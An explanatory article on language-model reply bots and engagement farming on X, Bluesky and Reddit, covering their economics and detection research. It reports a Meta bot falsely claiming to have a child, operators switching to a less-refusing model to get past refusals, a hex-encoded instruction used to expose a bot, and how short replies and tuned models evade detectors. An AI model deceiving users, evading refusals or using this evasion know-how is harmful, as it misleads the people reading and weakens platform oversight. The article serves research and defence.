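# Language model agents in social media reply sections and engagement farming

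## What automated reply accounts are and why they multiplied

An automated reply account is a social media account on which software writes and posts replies without a person approving each one. These accounts operate on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit, Bluesky, Facebook and most other platforms where strangers can reply to each other in public. Older ones pasted stock phrases. Many current ones use a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write replies that read as if a person wrote them but have little substance.

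When someone posts about their work on X, a handful of strangers often reply within minutes. The replies are on topic and agreeable but add nothing, and they end with a question. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, called them "generic, banal commentary slop" and thought the question was meant to waste more of the poster's time.

In January 2024, Terry Hughes, a coral researcher at James Cook University in Australia, searched X for mentions of the Great Barrier Reef and found hundreds of cryptocurrency accounts marvelling at farm pollution in slightly different words. *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots*, a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes two explanations. Some people suspected a campaign to distract from climate change. Timothy Graham, who studies bot networks at Queensland University of Technology, suspected that the accounts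 were replying to a bot that was replying to other bots, probably to gather followers and some history before a sale, in which case nobody behind them had any view about the reef.

### Kinds of account

It helps to sort these accounts by what their operators want, since much the same software can serve all of them.

An engagement farmer posts to collect views, replies or followers, for money or reach, rather than to take part in the conversation. The bland replies that end with a question mostly look like engagement farming.

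Some automated reply accounts are used to sell products. On Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software, a service called ReplyGuy says it monitors keywords on Reddit and Twitter and automatically posts replies that mention a client's product "casually and naturally". By default, the replies come from ReplyGuy's own pool of accounts, according to the company's FAQ, quoted in 404 Media's *AI is poisoning Reddit to promote products and game Google*, so the apparent satisfied customer has no visible tie to the seller. Reddit has banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy advertised as examples.

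Scammers often pose as helpers. When someone posts that they have lost access to a cryptocurrency wallet, several accounts may reply with the email address of a fake support desk. Many of these are trigger bots, automated accounts that reply when a post contains a chosen keyword. The technique is not fraudulent in itself. *TBTrackerX* (Akhtar, Masood and colleagues, 2026) found that "metamask" (the name of a wallet) and "hacked" attract scammers, while "logo" and "essay" attract accounts offering ordinary freelance services.

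A political sock puppet poses as an independent citizen while someone else controls it. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented at least 686 of them on X during the 2024 US election. They had European-sounding names and profile pictures of Donald Trump, Christian symbols or simple cartoons. If X's claims are right, the practice continues. The company said in August 2026 that it had found 200,000 Chinese bots. About 200 of them concentrated on opposing AI data centers, according to *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026).

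Disclosed bots are accounts openly labelled as automated. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot that answers people who tag it on X. In 2024 Meta tested another on Facebook, which replied to questions in groups that had gone unanswered for an hour. A label tells readers only that a reply is automated, not whether it is true. In one education forum, Meta's bot wrote that it had a child in New York City's program for gifted pupils, a claim that Willison (2024), in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, called inexcusable.

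AI-assisted replies differ from all of these because a language model drafts them but a person chooses and posts them. Product Hunt's *ReplyGuyxAI* listing describes a tool in which the user pastes in a post, specifies a tone, and picks from five drafts. The user has at least read the post and decided to answer it. Readers can't easily recognize this difference, though. Replyal's makers advertise both a button that drafts a reply on request and a mode that sends replies around the clock, and a reader cannot know which one the account's owner used.

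It is nearly as hard to tell an account's purpose from a single reply. Much of what the 686 political accounts posted was about hockey, baseball and football, which Linvill and Warren interpret as camouflage. Anyone who saw one of those replies would have taken the account for a sports fan, or at worst an engagement farmer.

### How the software fits together

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given an instruction, called a prompt, it can write a passage in response. The model cannot read or post to a social network on its own, so the operator needs a second program that fetches a post, puts its text into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and publishes the output.

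These programs communicate through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one piece of software request data or actions from another. WikiTextBot, an old and harmless Reddit account, shows what a bot can do with an API alone. *More chatter and less connection*, from the University of Georgia, explains that Reddit's API let the bot check every post on the site against one fixed rule: if the post contains a Wikipedia link, reply with a summary of that page. A reply account built on a language model typically uses two APIs, the platform's and the model provider's.

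In an agent, the language model also chooses what to do next, such as which threads to open, whether to answer and when to come back. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes people giving such agents a starting personality and letting them run across the internet with little oversight by early 2026. Its author maintains a widely used software library and had just rejected one agent's code. Sellers use the word "agent" more loosely. Many products sold as social media agents may run a fixed loop of fetching, drafting and posting, and buyers have little way to tell.

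### Why the reply section

A new account has no followers, so almost nobody sees what it posts, but its replies appear under posts that already have readers. The post's author usually gets a notification, and everyone who opens the thread may see the reply. The post also supplies the subject, so the operator doesn't have to think of one.

The network Linvill and Warren studied is the best evidence that accounts with few followers can get views by replying. Its accounts posted nothing but replies. They averaged about 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake, and by mid-September 2024 their more than 130,000 posts had received 3,131 likes, or roughly one for every 40 posts. Still, a typical post received several dozen views, which would come to several million across the network. Linvill and Warren compare the accounts, which never answered anyone who replied to them, to yard signs that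 people read in passing.

Commercial sellers make the same argument more enthusiastically. The Product Hunt page for *Replyal* advertises that one reply under a viral post can bring hundreds of followers, but it gives no figures on how often this happens.

Platforms also use software to rank replies and decide which ones a reader sees first, and on X a subscription helps. ClickGuard, a company that sells protection against fake clicks, writes that replies from paying accounts appear above those from free ones regardless of quality. It cites an analysis of 18.8 million posts in which paying accounts had roughly 6 to 10 times the median reach of free ones. The comparison probably overstates the subscription's effect, since people who pay for X are likely to be more practised users anyway. Still, for $8 a month an operator can buy an account a better place under other people's posts. All the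 reef accounts that Hughes found had paid for verification.

### From keyword scripts to reply guy tools

Automated argument is older than any of these platforms. *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026) starts its history in the spring of 1994 on Usenet, an early system of text discussion groups. For most of the time since then, such accounts have run on scripts with a list of keywords and stock phrases.

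Scripts were fast and repetitive. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) describes a test in which the first trigger bot answered a baited post in under nine seconds. For *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024), Acharya, Saad and colleagues posted about 25,000 fake pleas for help with cryptocurrency wallets from four Twitter accounts between October 2022 and January 2023 and recorded who responded. Scam accounts sent 28,424 replies, and about a third of these repeated a text already in the collection.

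The other two thirds of the replies suggest that bots did more than copy and paste before language models. ChatGPT appeared only halfway through the experiment, and most of the texts were already distinct, perhaps because changing a greeting or an email address is enough to make them so. But the scripts could not understand the posts they answered. In March 2024, Akhtar and colleagues were still drawing thousands of replies with posts that consisted of a short request for help, a keyword and a meaningless string of digits.

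Language models made it possible for an automated account to write a reply that fit the post above it and differed from the account's previous one, at almost no extra cost. The first well-documented case is fox8, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts under common control (a botnet). Yang and Menczer (2023) described it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* and named it after one of the websites it promoted. Replies made up 36% of its output. The accounts also followed and reposted one another and used stolen selfies.

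Yang and Menczer found them because the operator's software had mistakenly posted some of ChatGPT's stock refusals to forbidden requests as ordinary tweets. They searched for "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT, but some of the rest kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, and the researchers used those links to find the whole network. Some of the leaked messages said that the model could not browse Twitter to look at a particular tweet, apparently because the operator had asked for a reply without supplying the post.

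Finding such accounts without a leak is much harder because detectors also flag some human writing. A detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-written items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written items it wrongly flags. When machine-written items are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are automated, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 18 bots and 49 people, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong.

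Yang and Menczer used OpenAI's text classifier to build a test that separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human accounts fairly well. When they tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave even "thank you" and "amen" scores above the cut-off.

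For a while, stray messages continued to reveal which models operators used. From such messages, Linvill and Warren could tell that the political network they studied had begun with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse less. By then, freelancers were building such bots for sale. Awais Yousaf, a freelancer in Pakistan, told the ABC that a "ChatGPT Twitter bot" cost between $30 and $500, and that nearly 90% of the bots Yousaf now built involved AI.

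Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, more than doubled its membership between October and December 2024. That December, accounts there began to "respectfully disagree" with people's posts, apparently to provoke replies and prolong arguments. *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* (Willison, 2024) reproduces part of a prompt that one of the accounts had leaked. The prompt called for a clear and respectful disagreement in under 300 characters and included a sample, which criticized someone who had taken no position and had only said that they needed time to think about a complex issue.

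The motive for running these accounts was unclear. Bluesky offered no way to earn money from a following, and contrarian replies seemed unlikely to attract one. A user called rahaeli, who had watched the behavior shift from week to week, guessed that a toolmaker was refining software on real users before renting it out. The evidence for that is thin because the leaked prompt came from an account that no longer exists, and Willison had no public copy to link to. There is better evidence that something of the kind was going on. ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*, an Associated Press story from the same month, describes users reporting seemingly automated, divisive comments in replies, as well as a group of German-language accounts with similar biographies posting under newspaper articles. It also notes that little data was available.

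Whether or not rahaeli was right about Bluesky, automated replying became software for rent. By February 2026 these products were called "reply guy tools", after the slang for a man who answers every post a stranger makes. They differ mainly in how much they leave to the customer. The Chrome Web Store's *Reply Guy* extension scans the page while its user browses, skips politics and crypto scams, and points out the posts most worth answering. Fireply AI 2.0, listed on the launch-tracking site hunted.space, offers "24/7 autonomous work" in the customer's own style, with the first 40 replies free. The makers pitch these tools to founders, developers and "content creators", people with a real name and something to sell, a very different group from the crypto swindlers of 2022. X has still treated the practice as spam, and The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise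 from users* (2026) reports one purge in July.

Leaked refusals have become an unreliable sign of automation because a simple keyword filter removes them, so investigators now have to provoke mistakes. In *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, Arntz (2026) describes how the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado chatted with several accounts that all asked the same questions in the same order, as a script would, and stayed in character when accused of being bots. Majado then sent one of them an instruction, encoded as hexadecimal numbers, to reply with a single word, and it replied "Pineapple". A script limited to canned replies is unlikely to have done this. A language model could have decoded the instruction, but so could a person with a decoding tool, so Arntz does not conclude which was replying.

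## How a reply farm works and how it earns money

People who run reply farms rarely describe their business in public, so researchers have learned about it mostly by posting bait and studying the accounts that reply. In the fullest study of this kind, Akhtar and colleagues used a system called TBTrackerX to attract trigger bots on X and then checked on them for most of a year. The study covered scammers, sellers of illicit goods and freelancers, but hardly any of the engagement farmers who leave bland praise under strangers' posts. Engagement farmers face many of the same practical problems, but researchers know much less about how they operate.

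### The bait account

From March 1 to March 30, 2024, the researchers used a single X account to post a short plea for help every 12 hours, each containing one of ten keywords. To choose the keywords, they started with 30 words that earlier studies, journalists and platforms had linked to bots, found that 19 still drew replies, and removed some that overlapped. They did not answer any replies. Twelve hours after each post, they collected the replies, the profiles of the accounts that sent them, and up to 100 of each account's latest replies to other people.

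The bait drew 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Akhtar and colleagues sorted these into four campaigns according to the keyword that had attracted them.

| Campaign | Keywords | Accounts | Replies to the bait | Most common way to make contact | Suspended by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | metamask, trustwallet, hacked | 1,201 | 2,019 | Email address | 67% |
| Illicit products | IPTV, shrooms | 724 | 1,072 | Name of another account | 57% |
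| False giveaways and romance | cashapp, sugar daddy | 504 | 977 | Direct message | 65% |
| Freelance services | logo, graphic designer, essay | 247 | 384 | Link | 13% |

(IPTV is television over the internet, here mostly pirated. The campaigns add up to slightly more than 2,647 accounts, presumably because a few accounts answered keywords from more than one.)

The researchers treat the first three campaigns as malicious and the freelancers as benign. To test whether the bait had caught bots and not people, they asked three annotators to check the accounts that were still active for repeated phrasing, shared templates and regular posting times. The annotators labeled 96% of them bots and 4% human. This result is more convincing for the scammers than for the freelancers, since a real designer who pastes the same pitch under every request for a logo would look much like a bot. One of the supposed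 bots also asked what the string of digits in the bait post meant, which would be unusual for a script that responds to keywords.

### From the post to the handover

Trigger bots look for their keywords in replies as well as in original posts. About 40% of what the fake support accounts wrote was in answer to somebody else's reply. In a preliminary test, Akhtar and colleagues put English keywords into posts in other languages, and non-English keywords into English posts. The bots replied in the language of the post, not the keyword. The researchers infer that the software finds the keyword, then identifies the post's language, and then produces a reply in that language with a contact detail inserted. This inference is plausible, but they saw only the output.

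There is fairly direct evidence that the fake support accounts used a template. Just over half of their replies to the bait (1,031) had a bracketed email address in the middle of a sentence, as if software had filled a slot. The wording around the address varied from one account to the next, but the advice to email a support desk was the same.

The researchers used the language model RoBERTa to turn each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They scored the similarity of two replies as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. About half of the scores within each campaign fell between 0.95 and 0.97. The researchers then compared the replies by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and up to 95% of these scores were below 0.30. They conclude that the operators paraphrased systematically,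 possibly to get past filters that catch duplicate posts.

The high similarity scores are weaker evidence of coordination than they look, because the freelancers' replies also scored mostly above 0.90, and nobody thinks the freelancers were working together. Different wording around the same email address is much better evidence.

The study did not establish which of the paraphrased replies, if any, a language model wrote. Akhtar and colleagues ran the replies through two detectors that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The detectors flagged 72% and 84% of the fake support accounts as likely users of AI-generated text. They also flagged 71% and 77% of the freelancers, but only about a fifth of the giveaway accounts, whose replies were often as short as "DM me". The researchers report no comparison with replies known to come from people, so the number of false alarms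 is unknown. They also mention older tools that could have produced the same variety, such as machine translation and text spinners, which swap words for synonyms.

More than three quarters of the giveaway accounts had at some point sent five or more replies in a row, no more than 15 seconds apart. By contrast, more than 80% of the fake support accounts left gaps of five minutes or longer, apparently to pass for a person with other things to do. Most of the malicious accounts posted through X's Android or iPhone app, whereas nearly half of the freelancers used the website. Farms may run racks of real phones or software that imitates phones, but the data cannot distinguish between the two.

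Operators also spread the work over many accounts. Each account answered the bait less than twice on average. Of the malicious accounts, 49% were less than three months old, created in January or February 2024. Nearly all had a profile picture, but only about a fifth of the fake support accounts had a written description.

A new account with no followers looks suspicious, so farms supply followers too. The typical follower of a fake support account followed around 250 accounts and had posted once, just enough to avoid an empty profile. These followers advertised nothing. Their only apparent use was to make the accounts that did the replying look established. In the other two malicious campaigns the followers looked more ordinary, and the researchers suspect a mixture of fake accounts and real people. (The bait account picked up more than 145 followers of its own in the month, without trying.)

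Targets seldom pay through the reply itself. It directs them to whoever runs the swindle or sale, whom Akhtar and colleagues call a master. They could not see the masters, so they counted each distinct email address, link or account name as one. By this count, the fake support campaign had 356 masters, 20 of whom each had at least ten accounts promoting them. The illicit product campaign had 302 masters, nine of whom each had at least ten accounts. No two freelancers gave the same contact detail.

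This is the study's best evidence that the malicious accounts belonged to organized groups, although the number of masters is very uncertain. One scammer can easily open a dozen email addresses, so there may have been fewer masters than the count suggests, each controlling more accounts. The giveaway campaign mostly had no separate master. Some 355 of its accounts invited the target to continue by direct message, and 88.5% of them accepted such messages, compared with 8.8% of the fake support accounts.

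Akhtar and colleagues propose that the masters are supplied by account farms, businesses that create, sell and manage both the accounts that reply and the accounts that follow them. This is the least supported part of their description, because they did not observe a sale or identify a supplier. They noticed that accounts replying to quite different keywords had similar profiles and followers, and they cite other research on markets for social media accounts. In the Chinese network that Moon described, only one account in a thousand was posting about data centers, which would fit a supplier with many customers or, equally well, one operator with many accounts in reserve.

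### What happened to the accounts

By the end of December 2024, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the accounts in each malicious campaign. Others, including 18% of the accounts selling illicit products, had changed their names or disappeared without being suspended. That left 640 malicious accounts still active.

However, when the researchers checked the 640 "active" accounts again in January 2025, most had posted no replies since July 2024. Many of the fake support accounts had also lost followers. Akhtar and colleagues interpret both changes as evasion, with the operators letting the accounts go quiet and detaching them from their fake followers so that X would not find them. But the operators may have simply abandoned the accounts, and X may have removed the followers. Either way, the 640 accounts are a poor measure of how many bots were still working, though they are better evidence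 that X missed many bots while they were posting replies.

The researchers then tested whether software could recognize the malicious accounts from their profiles and one reply each. They trained 15 kinds of classifier on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of the wanted accounts that the classifier finds):

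F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best classifier was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It scored 0.88 out of 1 at separating malicious accounts from benign ones and 0.92 at assigning accounts to the four campaigns. Phi-4, a small language model given only three examples per category, did almost as well. The text of the reply and the type of contact detail mattered most. Without them, XGBoost's score on the first task fell from 0.88 to 0.67.

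Neither score measures how well software can tell a bot from a person, because the data included no ordinary users. The classifier separates fake support desks from logo designers, which is useful but much easier. It also had trouble with scams it had not seen before. When trained only on freelancers and giveaway accounts, it had a recall of 0.24 on fake support accounts. Adding 1% of the unfamiliar accounts to the training data raised this to 0.73, so a platform that keeps finding fresh examples could probably keep up.

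### Where the money comes from

In the simplest case, the victim pays. Earlier research cited by Akhtar and colleagues traced 38.4 bitcoin to fake support scams of this kind, worth well over a million dollars even at bitcoin's lowest price in 2024. This total is a minimum because researchers can count only the thefts they trace.

Engagement farmers don't steal from anyone, and many people assume that X pays them. That assumption was once reasonable. When X (then Twitter) announced its first scheme for paying users in 2023, Elon Musk promised paying subscribers a share of the revenue from ads in reply threads, TechSpot reported. Subscribers whose posts attracted many replies stood to gain, whether or not the replies were any good.

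The current rules are much less favorable to reply farms. In September 2026, X began replacing its Creator Revenue Sharing scheme with the one described in X's *Original Content Rewards Program*. To join, a user must have a Premium subscription, at least 500 verified followers, and at least 500,000 views from verified users over the previous 90 days. These views must come from the Home Timeline, the feed people see when they open X, and views on replies do not count. Applicants must also verify their identity with the payment company Stripe, which makes it hard for one person to enroll many accounts.

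Once a user is admitted, X pays them every two weeks if they have earned at least $30. For each post, it counts at most one view per Premium subscriber, and only when at least half of the post is visible on their Home Timeline. A reply that someone reads after opening a thread therefore earns nothing. The rules don't say whether a reply earns money when X shows it by itself in someone's Home Timeline. Even then, an automated reply would be ineligible because X excludes anything created or posted by automated means, though X can enforce this only where it recognizes the automation.

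For a farm that wants payouts from X, replies now serve mainly to advertise the account. They can attract followers, who may later see the account's original posts on the Home Timeline, and those views can earn some money. The operator has to pay for the replies in the meantime.

On July 16, 2026, while the old payment scheme was still in force, X also removed nearly 4,000 accounts from revenue sharing, according to a post by its head of product, Nikita Bier. Business Today Kenya's *Changes on X Creator Revenue Sharing Program* reproduces the post. The accounts had asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied. A person can do this kind of engagement farming by hand, so the figure is not a count of automated reply accounts and should not be added to the 42,000 that X removed in its purge of chatbot accounts the same month.

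In the same post, Bier wrote that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment period and would redirect more than $1 million to the original creators. According to Social Media Today, Bier had reported that payouts to accounts that mainly repost other people's material were already down by about 80% in 2026. If that is accurate, X can considerably reduce a type of farming when X itself pays the farmers.

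Bier thinks most of the 42,000 chatbot accounts were after income from sponsors, which does not pass through X. In a follow-up post, which Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes in full, Bier wrote that "the bulk of them" had been posting empty commentary about artificial intelligence to grow the accounts until AI companies offered to pay them for promotion.

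X published no data with this statement, named no sponsors, and did not explain how it knew what the operators hoped for. Bier added that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated, a figure that seems more like emphasis than measurement. The general claim is still believable, because sponsors pay for an audience without asking how the account gathered it, and AI commentary is a sensible subject for someone who wants AI companies as customers.

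Some sponsors have paid for posts more directly. Under an arrangement called "InfoFi" (information finance), cryptocurrency projects gave tokens and other perks to people who spread their messages on X, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026, X banned apps that reward users for posting and cut off their access to its API. Bier blamed the apps for a flood of AI-written posts and reply spam, and predicted an improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". The Block reported the effect on one such project in *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026). Services like ReplyGuy, which post recommendations for a client's product, run a simpler version of the same business, in which the client pays for the replies rather than for an audience.

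An operator can also grow an account and sell it. Timothy Graham suspected that this was the purpose of the Great Barrier Reef bots described in *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots*. Older accounts attract less suspicion than new ones. About 18% of the malicious accounts that replied to the TBTrackerX bait dated from 2022 or earlier. Some of these may have been bought, but they may equally have been hacked or kept in reserve by the people who opened them. The evidence that reply farms earn money from account sales is circumstantial, and neither study includes a sale price.

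### The profit on one reply

Whatever the source of income, an operator who is in it for money will continue only while the average reply brings in more than it costs. The expected profit is

profit = I − G − P − qV

where I is the expected income from the reply, G is the cost of generating it, and P is the cost of finding a post and publishing the reply. The last term is the expected loss from suspension: q is the probability that this reply leads X to suspend the account, and V is what the operator loses if it does.

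This example follows an account that posts replies to gain followers and then sells promotion to sponsors, the business that Bier described. Some of the numbers are published prices. The rest are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow, and nobody outside these farms knows the true values.

This estimate assumes that one reply in 20 brings a follower and that each follower eventually earns the farm $1 in promotion fees. The expected income is then 5 cents per reply. This is probably optimistic, since the political network that Linvill and Warren studied received only one like for every 40 posts.

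This estimate assumes a small language model that costs 20 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and $1 per million it writes. Generating a reply with 700 tokens of input and 60 of output would then cost 0.02 cents.

*Posting (published prices).* X charges software half a cent to read a post and 1.5 cents to publish one, according to Czuryszkiewicz (2026), writing on the blog of bundle.social, a social media software company. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, found the prices unchanged on October 4. If the software reads one post for each reply, each reply costs 2 cents.

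*Suspension (assumed).* X suspends the account after 5,000 replies on average, so q, the chance of suspension per reply, is 1 in 5,000. The operator then loses $50, of which $8 is for a new month of Premium and $42 is promotion fees that the lost followers would still have brought in. The expected loss is 1 cent per reply.

The profit per reply is 5 − 0.02 − 2 − 1 = 1.98 cents. At that rate, 1,000 replies a day, spread over several accounts, would make a daily profit of about $20. The next table changes one term at a time.

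| Countermeasure | Term it changes | New value | Profit per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.98 cents |
| X ranks the replies lower, so they bring half as many followers | Income | 2.50 cents | −0.52 cents |
| The model's provider bans the operator, whose next model costs ten times as much | Generation | 0.20 cents | 1.80 cents |
| X doubles its API prices | Posting | 4.00 cents | −0.02 cents |
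| X suspends accounts twice as often | Suspension (q) | 2.00 cents | 0.98 cents |
| Identity checks make a lost account twice as costly | Suspension (V) | 2.00 cents | 0.98 cents |

The language model costs so little that a tenfold price increase would reduce the farm's profit by less than a fifth of a cent per reply. A provider that bans an operator will therefore achieve little by raising the operator's costs. The ban may still do some good by interrupting the work, or by forcing the operator to use a model that writes less convincingly, which would reduce the farm's income.

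Posting costs matter much more, at least for operators who use the official API. Until early 2026, X sold access at a flat rate, with plans at $200 and $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*), so an extra reply cost nothing until the account reached its limit. Operators now pay for each reply and for each post the software reads, including those it doesn't answer. If it read five posts for each one it answered, reading alone would cost 2.5 cents per reply and eliminate the profit in the example.

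X charges 20 cents to publish a post that contains a link, so adding a link would turn the example into a loss of more than 16 cents per reply. This should discourage sellers who need people to click. It is less of a problem for fake support desks, whose 2,019 replies to the TBTrackerX bait contained only 89 links but 1,225 email addresses.

Operators can avoid all of these API fees by having software use X's website or phone app as a person would. Many farms probably do this already, because X also restricts which posts software may answer through the API. The phone-based accounts in TBTrackerX may have worked this way. These operators pay for phones, internet connections and programming instead, so a higher API price would mostly affect developers who follow the rules.

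Expelling an account from X's payment scheme makes no difference in the example, where all the money comes from sponsors, but it would reduce I for a farmer who relies on payouts. The January ban on apps that reward posting reduced I for people who posted for tokens. Such measures can be very effective against one kind of farm and have no effect on another.

The profit in this example is also fragile. If one reply in 40 brought a follower instead of one in 20, the farm would lose about half a cent per reply, even before anyone took action against it. Some farms may well be losing money, though the sellers of reply tools still collect their fees.

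Scammers can profit from a much lower success rate. At the example's costs, 10,000 replies cost about $300, so a fake support desk breaks even if one of them leads to a $300 theft. Its true costs are probably lower, because its accounts are disposable. About 55% of the fake support accounts that answered the bait were less than three months old. Because the accounts have few genuine followers to lose, a suspension costs the operator little more than the price of another account.

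## How machine-written replies and automated accounts are detected

Suspending a reply farm's accounts costs the farm money, but the platform has to find them first. A platform or a researcher can look for them by examining the text of a reply, the record of the account that posted it, or the behavior of many accounts at once. These methods need no help from the company that runs the language model, unlike watermarks, which the company has to add while the model is writing.

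Even a perfect text detector would not show whether an account is automated, because it would also flag AI-assisted replies that a person chose and posted. Evidence about the account shows more directly who is posting, and evidence about groups of accounts can suggest that one operator runs them.

### The words of a single reply

Language models tend to choose probable words more often than people do. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this tendency to detect machine-written text without learning from examples of it. The test uses a language model, which need not be the one that wrote the text.

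1. At each position in the text, the scoring model gives a probability to every word that could come next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a later paper that builds on the method, the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11.
2. The software makes 10,000 alternative versions of the text by drawing a substitute for each word from these probabilities. It leaves the preceding words as they were, so the scoring model has to run only once.
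3. It compares the probability of the actual text with the probabilities of the alternatives:

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the sum of the log probabilities of the words in the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum across the alternatives. The score d is the number of standard deviations by which the text's log probability exceeds that mean. In tests by Bao and colleagues, human-written passages scored around 0 and machine-written ones around 3. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and flags everything above it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written stories, the detector caught 87% of those written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

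Replies are much shorter than stories, and this hurts the test badly. Suppose that each word in a machine-written text is, on average, more probable than its alternatives by a small amount δ, and that individual words vary around this average with standard deviation s. Over n words the excess adds up to nδ, but the random variation grows only as s√n, so

d ≈ nδ / (s√n) = √n × δ/s

If a detector's score grows with the square root of text length, and a model's 300-word texts score 3 on average, its 30-word replies will average about 3/√10, or 0.95. If human texts average 0 and all scores have a standard deviation of 1, a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. The detector then catches about 75% of the 300-word texts but only 8% of the 30-word replies.

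This model is rough because words in a real sentence are not independent, but measurements on real messages are close to its predictions. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) took messages that people had written on Reddit and Telegram and had language models write a counterpart to each, in the same thread and imitating the same person. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written message scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.62 on messages under 50 characters, 0.67 on those of 50 to 150, and 0.78 on longer ones. The rough model predicts 0.75 for a 30-word reply (about 170 characters).

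The detector also lacks the post that the reply answers. "Congratulations on the launch" is a fairly surprising way to begin a text, but an obvious reply to a launch announcement, whether a person or a model writes it.

A classifier trained on labeled examples can do much better, at least on text like its training data. The best one that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.92 on messages under 50 characters and 0.99 on messages over 150. These test messages came from the same two language models as the training messages. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.71 on single messages from the fox8 botnet, which was not in its training data.

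### Models that imitate particular people

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge in a Turing test with a classifier. They had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each reply in the style of a particular user. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and machine-written replies and tested it on other replies.

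At first, the detector's accuracy was at least 85%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then calibrated the models, adjusting them in various ways to write more like the users, and accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%. On X, hashtags and emojis were among the strongest clues before calibration, and average word length was the strongest afterward. Differences in emotional tone shrank but did not disappear.

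Pagan and colleagues also used cosine similarity, as Akhtar and colleagues did for scam replies, to compare the meaning of each machine-written reply with what the real user had written in the same place. As the replies became harder to detect, their median similarity to the real ones fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. When the researchers picked the candidate reply closest in meaning to the real one, similarity rose sharply, but the replies did not become consistently harder to detect. The researchers conclude that sounding human and meaning what a human would mean are competing goals for current models.

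This trade-off is a serious problem for a social scientist who wants to simulate a particular voter, but much less of a problem for a reply farm, which only needs replies that fit the post, whether or not a particular real person would have written them.

The 70–80% figure may also not carry over to current bots. The classifier was trained on output from the same models it was tested on, and a platform can't count on having such output. Eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ninth had 70 billion and was no harder to detect, so the researchers concluded that larger size does not help a model evade detection.

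Results from 2026 cast some doubt on that conclusion. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on messages from two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.74 on the smaller model's messages and 0.63 on the larger one's, while their own best classifier dropped only from 0.98 to 0.96. The two models came from different companies, so size may not fully explain the difference, but a detector that does tolerably on a small model can be not much better than chance on a larger one.

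In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) tested replies on X, though again with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Their classifier sorted replies into three categories: human, written by the ordinary model, and written by a version with extra training on real replies. The average F1 was 0.70 in English and 0.73 in German. Guessing among three categories would give about 0.33, so these scores are better than they look beside the two-way results of Pagan and colleagues. Replies from the version with extra training were the hardest to tell from human ones.

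Detectors have improved as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply gave leading language models a document and asked who wrote it. Across 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 documents by people, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, did about equally well. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.)

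The documents behind those rates were mostly essays, news articles, fiction and peer reviews, and they averaged 751 words, about 25 times the length of a 30-word reply. In the rough model above, a text 25 times as long gets a score five times as high. Detecting machine-written replies would be close to a solved problem if the same rates held for them, but the difference in length gives reason to doubt that they do.

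The newest models may be able to extract more from a short text than Fast-DetectGPT can. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, a far more specific judgment than whether a human or a machine wrote them. But this ability depends on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen in training, and a farm's new account has no earlier writing.

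These models also detect mixed authorship less reliably. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized machine-written prose in 96.5% of fully machine-written documents, but in only 81% of those where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text. Many AI-assisted replies would fall into the second category.

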